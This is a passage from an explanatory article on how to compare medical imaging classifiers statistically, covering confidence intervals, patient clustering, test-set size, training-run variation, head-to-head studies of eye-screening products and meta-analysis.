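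The p-value of 0.03 also does not account for any other comparisons. A team that tests its model against ten equally good rivals has up to a 40% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05, if the tests are independent. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a comparison of leukaemia classifiers, used the McNemar and DeLong tests with Holm's correction. With five comparisons, this correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, so 0.03 would not be enough.

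An interval for the difference that excludes zero can still include differences too small to matter. If a hospital would change products only for a gain of at least 0.01, an interval of 0.003 to 0.037 does not settle the decision, because it includes gains both below and above 0.01.

### Several images from one patient

All the formulas so far treat the images as independent. Two X-rays of the same patient often look alike, so a classifier that gets one wrong will probably get the other wrong too. The second X-ray then adds less information than an X-ray of a new patient would. If every patient has m images and the errors within a patient have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of

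1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) used 681 colonoscopy test images from 273 video sequences, or about 2.5 images per sequence. If study A had 2.5 images per patient and the correlation between images from the same patient were 0.5, the variance of its accuracy would be 1.75 times as large as with independent images. Its 500 images would give about as much precision as 286 independent ones, and the margin around its accuracy would grow from 0.021 to 0.028.

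Tests that ignore the correlation between images from the same patient find too many significant differences, according to work by Obuchowski cited in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. The usual remedy is to resample patients instead of images. For example, each bootstrap resample in *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) contained all the images of every patient drawn.

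The same method works for paired differences. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) compared programs that edit X-rays. Each resample included all the results from both programs for every patient drawn. One program led another by 1.7 percentage points, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.8.

Clustering can also undermine a McNemar test. Suppose that 10 of the 14 images that only model 1 got right were X-rays of one patient, and the other images each came from a different patient. Five patients would then favour model 1 and four would favour model 2, so there would be little evidence of a difference despite the p-value of 0.03. A reader who has only the table of counts can't detect this.

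### A survey of claims to outperform earlier methods

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. They included 126 papers on classification. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% supported their claims with a significance test. The median gap in accuracy between the top two methods was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images.

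For 43 of the classification papers, the team had enough information to estimate the "probability of a false claim", which is the probability that the runner-up was actually at least as accurate as the leader. It was above 5% in 86% of these papers and above 30% in 58%. If we treat the 43 papers as a sample of the wider field, the Wilson interval for the 86% is 73% to 93%.

Because both methods in a paper usually run on the same images, the calculation depends on how often they were both right. Call this share the overlap, o, and the two reported accuracies a₁ and a₂. The numbers of images that only the leader and only the runner-up got right are

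x₁ = n(a₁ − o), x₂ = n(a₂ − o)

The probability of a false claim is then

P(p₁ ≤ p₂), where (p₁, p₂, 1 − p₁ − p₂) ~ Dirichlet(x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1, n − x₁ − x₂ + 2)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of images that only the leader and only the runner-up would get right. The Dirichlet distribution describes the uncertainty about a set of proportions that add up to 1. The added ones and two come from assuming beforehand that all combinations of proportions are equally likely. The team estimated the probability by drawing random values from this distribution. A shortcut works when x₁ and x₂ are whole numbers, because the probability then equals the chance of getting at least x₁ + 1 heads in x₁ + x₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin. For the paired example above, that is the chance of at least 15 heads in 19 tosses, or about 0.01.

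Papers rarely report the overlap, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to assume one. They ran five network designs on 12 medical imaging tasks and found a median overlap of 0.67. Two highly accurate classifiers must overlap more than that. If one is right on 90% of the images and the other on 89%, both must be right on at least 0.90 + 0.89 − 1 = 79%. In such cases, the team replaced 0.67 with the nearest possible value, here 0.79. With that value, the two models never get the same image wrong, although real models share many errors.

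This replacement can greatly increase the probability, as these results for accuracies of 0.90 and 0.89 on 500 images show:

| Overlap | Only leader right | Only runner-up right | Both wrong | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 55 | 50 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.83 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 0.27 |
| 0.87 | 15 | 10 | 40 | 0.16 |
| 0.89 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0.02 |

The method has the same problem with the paired example. Readers who had only the accuracies of 0.94 and 0.92 would have to use an overlap of 0.86 instead of the true 0.912, and would get a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.01.

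To address doubts about the assumed overlap, the team ran a sensitivity analysis. They repeated the calculation with overlaps of 0.47 and 0.83, the 25th and 75th percentiles in their experiments, and reached the same overall conclusions. For accuracies of 0.90 and 0.89, however, an overlap of 0.47 is also impossible and has to be raised to 0.79, so the analysis covers only the range from 0.27 to 0.31. When the two accuracies average more than 0.915, even 0.83 is too low, and all three settings give the same answer. The analysis therefore did not test the high overlaps that are most plausible for accurate models.

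Still, the finding that most papers exceed 5% probably holds. In the example, which has the survey's median gap and median test size, the probability falls below 5% only if the runner-up correctly classifies at most one of the images that the leader gets wrong. The finding that 58% of papers exceed 30% is less certain, because a more realistic overlap could bring many of them below 30%. However, the formula also treats all images as independent and ignores any tuning on the test set, and both simplifications can make a claim look safer than it is.

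Researchers who have their own results for each case don't have to guess the overlap. They can enter those results in the team's online tool, Claims Reloaded, which also accepts published figures from reviewers.

An earlier survey, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), covered 221 papers on segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour) from the same conference. Only one of them reported confidence intervals. The survey reconstructed intervals for 77 papers, and in 65% of these the runner-up's score lay inside the leader's interval. Some of those leads could still be real, because the methods ran on the same images. In the paired example above, model 2's accuracy of 0.92 lies inside model 1's interval of 0.916 to 0.958, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero.

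### How many test images are enough

An interval can be unreliable if the test set is small. André and colleagues tested several ways of calculating intervals on 12 classification tasks, with 19 trained models for each task. For each model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's outputs and treated it as the true distribution. They then sampled up to 10,000 artificial test sets of each size from it and counted how often the interval contained the true value.

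With 10 cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy contained the true value about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap. By about 25 cases, the difference between the two methods was too small to matter. But an interval from 10 cases was typically about 0.5 wide, so even a reliable one was of little use.

Bootstrap intervals for balanced accuracy needed roughly 150 cases to contain the true value 94% of the time, compared with roughly 50 for accuracy. Most of the serious failures occurred on test sets with very unequal classes, where a rare disease may have only a few cases. The percentile bootstrap was the most dependable bootstrap method across metrics, and the basic bootstrap was usually the worst.

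Narrower intervals need many more images. A classification study typically needed about 250 cases for an interval 0.1 wide. For an interval 0.05 wide, it typically needed about 1,000 cases for balanced accuracy and more than 1,000 for AUC. The number needed for accuracy falls as accuracy rises. By the simple formula, an interval 0.1 wide needs about 246 images at an accuracy of 0.80 and about 87 at 0.94.

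Comparing two classifiers usually takes more images than measuring one, because the difference is small. To have an 80% chance that the interval for a true difference d excludes zero, a study needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/d²

For separate test sets, V is the sum of p(1 − p) for the two classifiers, and n is the size of each test set. With accuracies of 0.94 and 0.92, V is 0.130 and each study needs about 2,550 images. For a shared test set, V is the share of images that only one model gets right, minus d². If that share is 3.6%, as in the paired example, one set of about 700 images is enough. Smaller differences require many more images. Distinguishing 0.93 from 0.92 takes about 10,900 images in each of two separate test sets.

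Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) calculated that showing an accuracy gain of 0.01 requires at least eight times as many images as the median test set, or about 4,000. This figure also depends on the assumed overlap. For accuracies of 0.90 and 0.89, their formula gives a probability of a false claim below 5% with about 5,700 images if the overlap is 0.79, but with only about 1,400 if it is 0.87.

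### Variation between training runs

The intervals so far apply to classifiers that have already been trained. Researchers comparing training methods also need to account for the random choices made during training. If they trained a new classifier with each method, the difference of 0.02 might become 0.03 or 0.01 on the same test images.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added this variation to the survey's calculation. For segmentation scores, they combined the uncertainties as

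SE²_total = SE²_test + δ₁² + δ₂²

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the standard deviations of each method's score across training runs. They used a different calculation for accuracy, but the same sum gives a good idea of the effect. With δ = 0.01 for both methods, the standard error in the paired example rises from 0.0084 to 0.0165, and the interval widens from 0.003 to 0.037 to −0.012 to 0.052.

A larger test set does not reduce δ. Even with unlimited test images, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.014, so a difference smaller than about 0.028 could not be reliably detected from one run of each method. Sanchez and colleagues found that a lead of 1 point remains doubtful at any test size. Training each method several times and averaging the scores divides δ² by the number of runs. With ten runs of each method, the interval in the example would be about 0.001 to 0.039.

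The value of 0.01 is a rough guess, taken from earlier studies in which the standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. Those studies used small datasets, and Sanchez and colleagues, who chose the value, expect less variation on larger ones. For classification, the earlier studies measured AUC, but the simulation applied the value to accuracy. Some of the measured variation may also have come from the small test sets, in which case the calculation counts some test-set noise twice. In one lung cancer task with 91 test cases, two equally good runs would probably score slightly differently by chance.

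When a paper reports "0.94 ± 0.003", readers should check what the second number means. If it is the standard deviation over five training runs on the same 500 test images, it leaves out the uncertainty from the test sample, which is about ±0.021. Some papers instead give the standard deviation over cross-validation folds, which is a poor basis for an interval because the folds' training sets share most of their images.

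It is better to report variation across test images and variation between training runs separately, as *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* does, or to combine them explicitly. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* gives one interval from resampling the test images and, for some results, a second from resampling both the test images and the three training runs. With only three runs, though, the estimate of variation between runs is very uncertain.

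### Differences that no interval covers

None of these intervals allows for differences in patients, scanners or labels. They describe what would happen if a team drew new test cases from the same source and labelled them in the same way. Several of the earlier calculations for study A gave results far outside its intervals:

| Change to study A | Published result and interval | Result after the change |
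|---|---|---|
| Only patients with no images in the training set | Accuracy 0.940 (0.916 to 0.958) | 0.895 |
| Pneumonia in 40% of images instead of 10% | Accuracy 0.940 (0.916 to 0.958) | 0.827 |
| Study B's mix of mild and extensive pneumonia | Sensitivity 0.600 (0.462 to 0.724) | 0.814 |
| Correction for labels that wrongly mark 4% of disease-free images as pneumonia | Sensitivity 0.600 (0.462 to 0.724) | 0.95 |

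Testing on 50,000 images from the same hospital would shrink the margin around study A's accuracy to 0.002, but the accuracy would still be too high if the same leak affected the new images. The interval of −0.014 to 0.054 for the difference between A and B covers only the chance variation in the two published scores, so it is too narrow for judging which classifier is better. Measuring how much accuracy varies between hospitals requires results from several hospitals.

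## Test the classifiers on the same images

The comparison of studies A and B is missing the score that classifier B would get in study A's test. Investigators can obtain it by running both classifiers on the same images, with the same labels and rules, so that nobody has to adjust for differences in patients or scanners. *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), a review for the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), quotes its 2021 predecessor's conclusion that comparing eye-screening software across studies was "unlikely to lead to valid results".

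### Planning the study

Investigators should start by writing down what the classifier is for. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, put this step first because the use determines which products to invite and which errors matter most. If software decides which eye photographs a person needs to read, a missed case may go unseen, while a false alarm adds some reading time. Cleland and colleagues also say investigators should set the required sensitivity and specificity before the test.

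In *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022) recommend testing on consecutive or random patients from the setting where the classifier will work. When disease is rare, investigators can keep every diseased patient and a random sample of the others. If 100 of 10,000 women have cancer, they could test those 100 and a random 990 of the other 9,900, then multiply the number of false alarms by ten to estimate the total.

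The reference standard must not depend on the classifiers' answers. One Czech study in the UK NSC's review compared software with two groups of eye doctors on 1,154 patients. When all three agreed, as they did for 734 patients, the researchers took their answer as correct, so any mistake all three made counted as correct for all three. An expert committee decided only the other 420 cases. Labelling only the disagreements can show which of two classifiers is right more often, but not how accurate either one is.

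Investigators also need to know where each classifier's training images came from. The safest test images are ones that have never left the hospital. But Chalkidou and colleagues point out that people return for screening every year or two, so even a new test image may show someone whose older images helped to train the software.

The investigators then record each product's version and threshold and change neither until the test is over. A product that runs on its maker's servers could change midway, so it is worth rerunning some images at the end to check that the outputs are the same.

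Comparisons also need a rule for images that a classifier cannot analyse. The UK NSC's review gives counts from a German study by Poschkamp and colleagues, which tested how well two products, IDx-DR and RetCAD, detected more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy. RetCAD gave a result for 1,618 patients, but IDx-DR gave none for 473 of them, mostly because it could not analyse their images. The second row below recalculates IDx-DR's results as if a clinic had referred those 473 patients.

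| | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, failures left out | 1,145 | 0.902 | 0.830 |
| IDx-DR, failures referred | 1,618 | 0.933 | 0.591 |
| RetCAD, maker's threshold | 1,618 | 0.704 | 0.939 |
| RetCAD, threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity | 1,618 | 0.869 | 0.827 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold | 1,618 | 0.936 | 0.691 |

When failures are excluded, IDx-DR does better on both measures than RetCAD does in the fourth row. If failures are counted as referrals, RetCAD at its lower threshold has about the same sensitivity as IDx-DR and a specificity 10 percentage points higher. This second comparison may make RetCAD look better than it is, because the researchers adjusted its threshold and ran it on stored images, while IDx-DR ran in the clinic. Still, how failures are handled matters more here than the difference between the products.

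Finally, the investigators keep every classifier's answer for every patient, so that they can analyse the differences in pairs.

### Comparing methods instead of products

Testing finished classifiers on the same images compares the products, which may differ in their training data and settings as well as their methods. To compare the methods, researchers must train each one on the same images, including any used for pretraining, and choose settings using the same validation set.

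Researchers must also put equal effort into tuning each classifier. If a team tries 50 settings for its own network but runs a rival with default settings, the difference in accuracy partly reflects the extra tuning. One solution is to give every method the same limit, such as 30 training runs or 100 hours on the same computer. Neither limit is completely neutral, because some methods have more settings to tune and some train more slowly. The team can report each method's best validation result after 10, 20 and 30 runs to show whether it was still improving when tuning stopped.

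The training policy also needs thought, since freezing the pretrained weights changed the ranking in Vangala's experiment on children's X-rays.

### When a model is unavailable

Many papers describe a model without releasing it. Researchers who want to test such a model should first ask its owners for the trained weights. Owners who refuse may still agree to run the model themselves on unlabelled test images and return the scores. Researchers can also run the new classifier on the older paper's test set, if that set is public and its split is known.

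As a last resort, the researchers can retrain the model from its published description. Before using it in the new comparison, they should train and test it on the original data and split to check that they can reproduce the published score.

Suppose a paper reports an AUC of 0.85 and a retrained copy of its classifier gets 0.80 on a new test set. If the copy also gets 0.85 on the original test set, the new set is probably harder. If it gets 0.80 there too, then probably either the retraining went wrong or the published score was too high. The scores don't need to match exactly, because they vary between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.005, two correct runs could differ by 0.014 on the same images.

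Statheros's team could not make this check for the five chest X-ray models it retrained, so faults in the retraining may explain part of the models' drops in AUC. When nobody can reproduce a model's published score, researchers should label the model a reimplementation in the results table and list the published score beside it.

### Eight products in English eye screening

In November 2025, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues published *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, the largest comparison of this kind in eye screening. England's National Health Service (NHS) invites people with diabetes to have their retinas photographed every year or two, and up to three people grade the photographs. The researchers wanted to know whether software could take over the first reading and clear low-risk patients.

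Eight of the 25 invited vendors took part. The test set contained all 202,886 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022, with about 1.2 million photographs. Removing visits with incomplete grading data left 201,438 visits by 126,365 people. No vendor had used these images in development. According to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*, the vendors could not enter the secure system where their software ran. The software had no access to the human grades.

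The reference standard was the final human grade for the worse eye. Three grades count as referable, meaning the patient may need to see a specialist: mild retinopathy with maculopathy (damage at the centre of the retina), moderate-to-severe retinopathy, and proliferative retinopathy (in which fragile new blood vessels grow). A result was positive if the software reported any retinopathy or could not read the images. The table gives the percentage of visits with a positive result, so the first four columns are sensitivities and the last is a false-positive rate.

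| Product | Mild with maculopathy | Moderate to severe | Proliferative | All referable | No retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 61.4 |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 26.4 |
| EyeCheckup AI | 94.8 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 95.8 | 50.6 |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 87.3 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 89.8 | 13.2 |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 83.7 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 87.2 | 38.9 |
| Remidio | 83.5 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 87.0 | 8.6 |
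| MONA | 79.9 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 84.2 | 4.3 |
| Retmarker | 79.5 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 83.7 | 18.2 |
| Visits | 18,620 | 3,881 | 1,978 | 24,479 | 131,669 |

Every product detected more than 95% of the moderate-to-severe and proliferative cases. The products differed most on mild retinopathy with maculopathy, which made up 76% of the referable cases and so largely determined overall sensitivity. NEC's sensitivity was 14.5 points higher than MONA's overall but only 2.7 points higher for proliferative disease.

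EyeArt is easy to rank above DRISTi because it found at least as many cases in every grade and raised fewer false alarms. NEC and MONA are harder to rank. NEC would have missed about 320 referable cases and sent 147,957 visits to human graders. MONA would have missed about 3,870 referable cases but sent only 45,860 visits.

The choice of standard also changes which products pass, so a buyer who chose it after seeing the results could justify any of several products. England expects human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% for referable disease, and six products met that. Of those, only Remidio also met the 80% standard for specificity. But the first human graders had a sensitivity of 94.6%, and only NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup matched it, with specificities between 30% and 60%. The UK NSC's review favoured these three for their sensitivity but noted their low specificity.

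These specificities count mild retinopathy without maculopathy as negative, although the products were meant to detect any retinopathy. EyeArt flagged 84.5% of such visits. Disease was present at these visits, but each flag counts as a false alarm when the target is referable disease. EyeArt's specificity is 60% by that definition and 74% among people with no retinopathy.

### Unreadable photographs and missed disease

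Human graders could not grade the photographs from another 5,622 visits. The programme sends these patients for further examination, so software that clears them makes an error. When Rudnicka and colleagues added these visits to the referable cases, MONA's sensitivity fell from 84.2% to 75.2% and Retmarker's from 83.7% to 78.5%, which put Retmarker ahead. The figures imply that MONA flagged about 36% of the ungradable visits and EyeArt about 96%.

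Counting unreadable images as positive is sensible for this use, because a person then looks at them. But it can make a product that rejects many images look better at finding disease. Software that rejected every image would have a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 100%. A separate count of rejected images would show how much of a product's sensitivity comes from rejections.

Label errors may also have inflated the false-positive rates. A second person checked the photographs from every visit where the first grader saw retinopathy, but from only 10% of the visits the first grader called normal. Rudnicka and colleagues cite evidence that human graders miss 11% of mild retinopathy. At that rate, about 4,400 of the 131,669 visits labelled "no retinopathy" would show mild disease. If the products detected these cases as often as other mild cases, label errors would explain about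 a third of MONA's false positives but only 5% of NEC's.

The same weakness favours the human graders. When the first grader missed a case and nobody checked it, the study counted the grader's answer as correct. The first graders' true sensitivity is therefore probably below 94.6%, although we can't tell from the study by how much.

The UK NSC does not currently recommend automated grading. Its 2026 review found enough evidence to try suitable products in a live service, where researchers could see how human graders respond to the extra referrals. The UK NSC (2026) accepted comments on the evidence until 3 August.

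### Earlier results for the same products

A product may do worse in a shared test than in its maker's own tests. In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested seven algorithms from five companies on photographs from US veterans' hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. Cleland and colleagues report that these results were worse than the vendors' in-house figures. Three of the five companies also took part in the NHS study. But because the vendors had insisted on anonymity, readers cannot match the 2021 results to products or measure how far any one product fell short of its vendor's figures.

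According to UK NSC's review, one algorithm found only 74% of the proliferative cases in a subset of images that experts had regraded, while the original human graders had found all of them. The paper did not name the algorithms, so a hospital using this one could not have learned about the safety problem by reading it.

Earlier figures can be hard to use even when the product is named. IDx-DR had a specificity of 83.0% in the German study and 60.3% in a Californian one. The Californian figure comes from only 80 patients who attended an eye examination, and most of those who did not attend had negative results from the software. Leaving out so many negative results would lower the measured specificity. Comparing the NHS results with figures like these could make a product appear to improve or decline when only the choice of patients had changed.

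### Four products in Tanzania

*Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (International Centre for Eye Health, 2026) summarises another comparison with named products. The study tested four products on 2,068 photographs of 689 people from a screening programme in Kilimanjaro. Graders from the English screening programme supplied the labels and found referable retinopathy in 379 people (55%).

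Three of the products had also been tested in the NHS study, so their rankings in the two studies can be compared. The NHS sensitivities below include ungradable visits, to match the main Tanzanian results.

| Product | Sensitivity, NHS | Specificity, NHS | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 74.5% | 83.9% | 79.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.7% | 70.3% |
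| MONA | 75.2% | 86.5% | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| SELENA+ | – | – | 91.8% | 72.9% |

OphtAI had the highest sensitivity and lowest specificity of the three products in London, and the reverse in Tanzania. Yet their balanced accuracies were within 2 points of each other in each place, so the products seem to differ mainly in how they trade missed cases against false alarms. That trade-off may have shifted because of different software versions, thresholds, cameras or patients, but the two studies cannot separate these causes.

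The Tanzanian researchers did not aim to identify the best product, and their study was too small to do so. Three products found all 93 proliferative cases and SELENA+ missed one. A product that found all 93 could still miss about 4% of such cases. In the much larger NHS study, the same three products missed between 2.9% and 4.2%.

The classifiers also differed in their support for offline use. Remidio's software worked offline as standard, and SELENA+ could also do so. Working offline may matter more than a few percentage points of specificity to a clinic with an unreliable internet connection.

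### The DREAM mammography challenge

Researchers had already compared many classifiers on hidden mammograms in the 2016–2017 DREAM challenge (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*). Teams submitted their algorithms as packaged software, and the organisers ran them on images behind a firewall. The algorithms had to predict which women would be diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months.

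The US images came from Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health care provider. The organisers used half for training, 20% for a public leaderboard and 30% for the final ranking. The final-ranking set covered 25,657 women, 283 of whom had cancer. The organisers used a Swedish set from the Karolinska Institute, with 68,008 women and 780 cancers, only for testing.

Of 126 teams, 31 submitted an algorithm for the final ranking. The best algorithm had an AUC of 0.858 on the US images and 0.903 on the Swedish ones. Schaffter's team thinks the Swedish cancers were easier to detect because women in Sweden went longer between screenings.

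The scores changed between the two countries, but the order of the top 20 algorithms barely did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is encouraging for shared tests, but the algorithms differed so much in quality that most of their ranks were easy to preserve. The median AUC of the 31 algorithms was only 0.611 when they used the images alone. This correlation does not show that three or four algorithms of similar quality would keep their order in another country. When Rothwell's team later ran four risk algorithms on UK mammograms, one did significantly worse on one make of machine.

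The challenge compared finished systems more than methods, because teams could train on outside data. Teams that had access to mammograms with the tumours marked scored significantly higher. After the competition, the eight best teams kept working with additional training data, and a method based on object detection overtook the original winner. The first ranking therefore partly reflected access to data.

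None of the individual algorithms matched the US radiologists. At the radiologists' sensitivity of 85.9%, the best algorithm had a specificity of 66.3%, compared with the radiologists' 90.5%. These algorithms are about nine years old, so the result is weak evidence about products on sale now. The hidden test sets and the second country are the parts of the design most worth copying.

### Missing vendors and local rankings

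Seventeen of the 25 vendors invited to the NHS study did not take part. The study's *Supplementary appendix* (2025) lists reasons for withdrawing, including doubts that the software would perform well on the data and an inability to deliver it in time. In Tanzania, the researchers tested four of the 26 products they identified, because others did not meet the criteria, declined or did not reply. The products in such studies are probably better than the market as a whole. But absence alone is weak evidence against a product, since SELENA+ did not take part in the NHS study and performed much like its rivals in Tanzania.

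Cleland and colleagues would admit only companies that agree to have their results published under their own names, and would publish the list of companies invited. Fewer companies may take part as a result, but this seems worthwhile because hospitals can't use anonymous results to decide which product to buy.

A ranking can also depend on the local population. Among White patients without referable disease in the NHS study, DRISTi flagged 54.4% and EyeArt 35.8%. Among Black patients without referable disease, the order reversed, with DRISTi flagging 37.8% and EyeArt 48.1%. EyeArt had the higher sensitivity in both groups. A programme concerned mainly with false alarms could therefore prefer a different product depending on whom it screens, so it should look at results for patients like its own.

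Thresholds chosen for another purpose can also distort a ranking. Six of the eight NHS products had a second approved threshold, meant for more severe disease, which gave fewer false positives and lower sensitivity for referable disease. The two products without a second threshold, MONA and Remidio, had the lowest false-positive rates in the main results. Part of the range from 4.3% to 61.4% may therefore reflect what each vendor set its product to detect. If vendors supply a continuous score for each patient, investigators can also compare the products at equal specificity.

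### Old versions and overused test sets

A large study can take years to publish, and by then a vendor may have replaced the version tested. The NHS study, for example, used photographs from 2021 and 2022 and came out in late 2025. The new version could be better or worse, or have a different threshold. Cleland and colleagues want vendors to be able to repeat the test whenever they release a new version. A shared platform makes this easier because the images, labels and analysis are already in place.

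Repeated tuning makes a test set less reliable even if its images are hidden. The DREAM organisers limited each team to nine scored submissions on the leaderboard, whose test set included about 190 women with cancer. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUC of 0.855 on that set has a standard error of about 0.017. If a team submitted nine equally good versions, its best score could be up to about 0.026 too high on average. The final ranking used images from different women, which removed this bias.

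Larger test sets can be reused more times before the results become misleading. With the 24,479 referable cases in the NHS study, the highest-scoring of nine equally good versions would gain only about 0.3 percentage points of sensitivity by chance. But a vendor could still tune its classifier to one programme, for example by adjusting the threshold to suit north-east London.

Public test sets have no such limits on use. Chalkidou and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies of retinopathy software, eight of which used one of the same two public collections. They recommend testing only a few versions of a product on any one set and stating in advance how the developer will choose them. A screening programme can go further because it screens new patients every week. It can keep the old images for practice and base each new ranking on consecutive patients screened after the developers froze their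 software.

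## Combine published results when no shared test exists

Sometimes nobody can run two classifiers on the same images, because the developers won't release the models or the hospitals can't share the data. Readers then have only the published results. A systematic review collects every study that meets criteria set in advance, and a meta-analysis combines their results in one calculation. Adding studies reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove differences in patients, scanners, labels and data splits.

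### Deciding which studies belong together

Reviewers should group studies by task and reference standard before averaging their results. Study A, with labels from report text, and study B, with labels from three radiologists, would go into separate groups. Reviewers should also separate internal test results from external ones. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 13 studies, separated the two for classifiers that read three-dimensional mammograms. Six studies had internal test results and eight had external ones, with one study counted in both groups.

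Results from papers that share a public test set are not independent. If ten teams test on the same children's X-rays, their results describe one group of children, and a reviewer who treats them as results from ten hospitals will calculate an interval that is too narrow.

Strict inclusion criteria can leave few studies to combine. *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound*, a 2025 review, accepted only studies with an external dataset. The reviewers read 211 articles in full and kept 27. Only 18 of those reported all four counts the meta-analysis needed: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

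Reviewers also judge each study's risk of bias, usually with a tool called QUADAS-2. It has four domains:

- Patient selection covers whether the team enrolled consecutive or random patients.
- The index test is the test under study, here the classifier. This domain covers matters such as whether the team fixed the threshold in advance.
- The reference standard domain covers whether the labels are likely to be right.
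- Flow and timing covers whether the analysis includes every patient, and how long after the scan the diagnosis came.

*Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) examined 48 reviews of diagnostic AI. Only 36 assessed the quality of the studies they included, and 27 of those used QUADAS-2. Of the 423 studies rated with the tool, 57.5% had a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection, and 26% to 37% did in each of the other domains.

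QUADAS-2 predates most of these classifiers and has no question about whether test patients also appear in the training set. Study A could therefore get a good rating even though it split its data by image. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is designed for prediction models that use AI. With either tool, reviewers should check the split, the duplicates and the tuning themselves.

### Pooling sensitivity and specificity together

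Averaging sensitivity and specificity separately across studies can make a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose one study uses a low threshold and reports a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60, while another study of the same classifier uses a high threshold and reports a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98. Both measures average 0.79. But both results have a diagnostic odds ratio of 73.5, and if that ratio holds at every threshold, a threshold in between would give about 0.90 for both measures.

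Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, show how averaging sensitivity and specificity can distort a comparison between doctors and AI. They reanalysed a study of 22 dermatologists and a skin cancer network. The dermatologists' average sensitivity and specificity fell below the network's ROC curve, which suggested that the network was better. But a summary ROC curve fitted to all 22 dermatologists had an AUC of 0.97, compared with the network's 0.94. The 0.97 is approximate because they read the dermatologists' results off a published graph, but plain averaging clearly understated the doctors' performance.

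The usual remedy is a bivariate random-effects model, which handles the two measures jointly. It works like this:

1. Each study has its own true sensitivity and specificity. The reported values differ from these by chance, and differ more when there are fewer cases.
2. The model converts each true value p to its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), also called the logit. Log odds can take any value, so the results always convert back to something between 0 and 1.
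3. It assumes that the studies' log odds follow a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation for each measure and a correlation between the two.
4. Software finds the five values that best fit the two-by-two tables.

In symbols, for study i with n₁ diseased and n₀ disease-free cases:

TPᵢ ~ Binomial(n₁ᵢ, Seᵢ), TNᵢ ~ Binomial(n₀ᵢ, Spᵢ)

(logit Seᵢ, logit Spᵢ) ~ Normal with means μ₁ and μ₀, standard deviations τ₁ and τ₀, and correlation ρ

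TP and TN are the numbers of diseased and disease-free cases that the classifier got right. In a fixed-effect model, τ₁ and τ₀ are zero, meaning that every hospital has the same true sensitivity and specificity. This is rarely believable for medical images.

### A narrow average inside a wide spread

Suppose eight hospitals test one classifier at the same threshold, each on 500 patients with pneumonia and 500 without. All the numbers are invented.

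| Hospital | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The confidence interval shows how precisely we know the average. A hospital that is thinking of buying the classifier needs a prediction interval, the range in which we would expect the result at a new hospital to fall. On the log-odds scale it is

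μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is 2.45 for eight studies. Giving each hospital equal weight, a simplification of the full model, produces these results:

| | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.68 to 0.98 |

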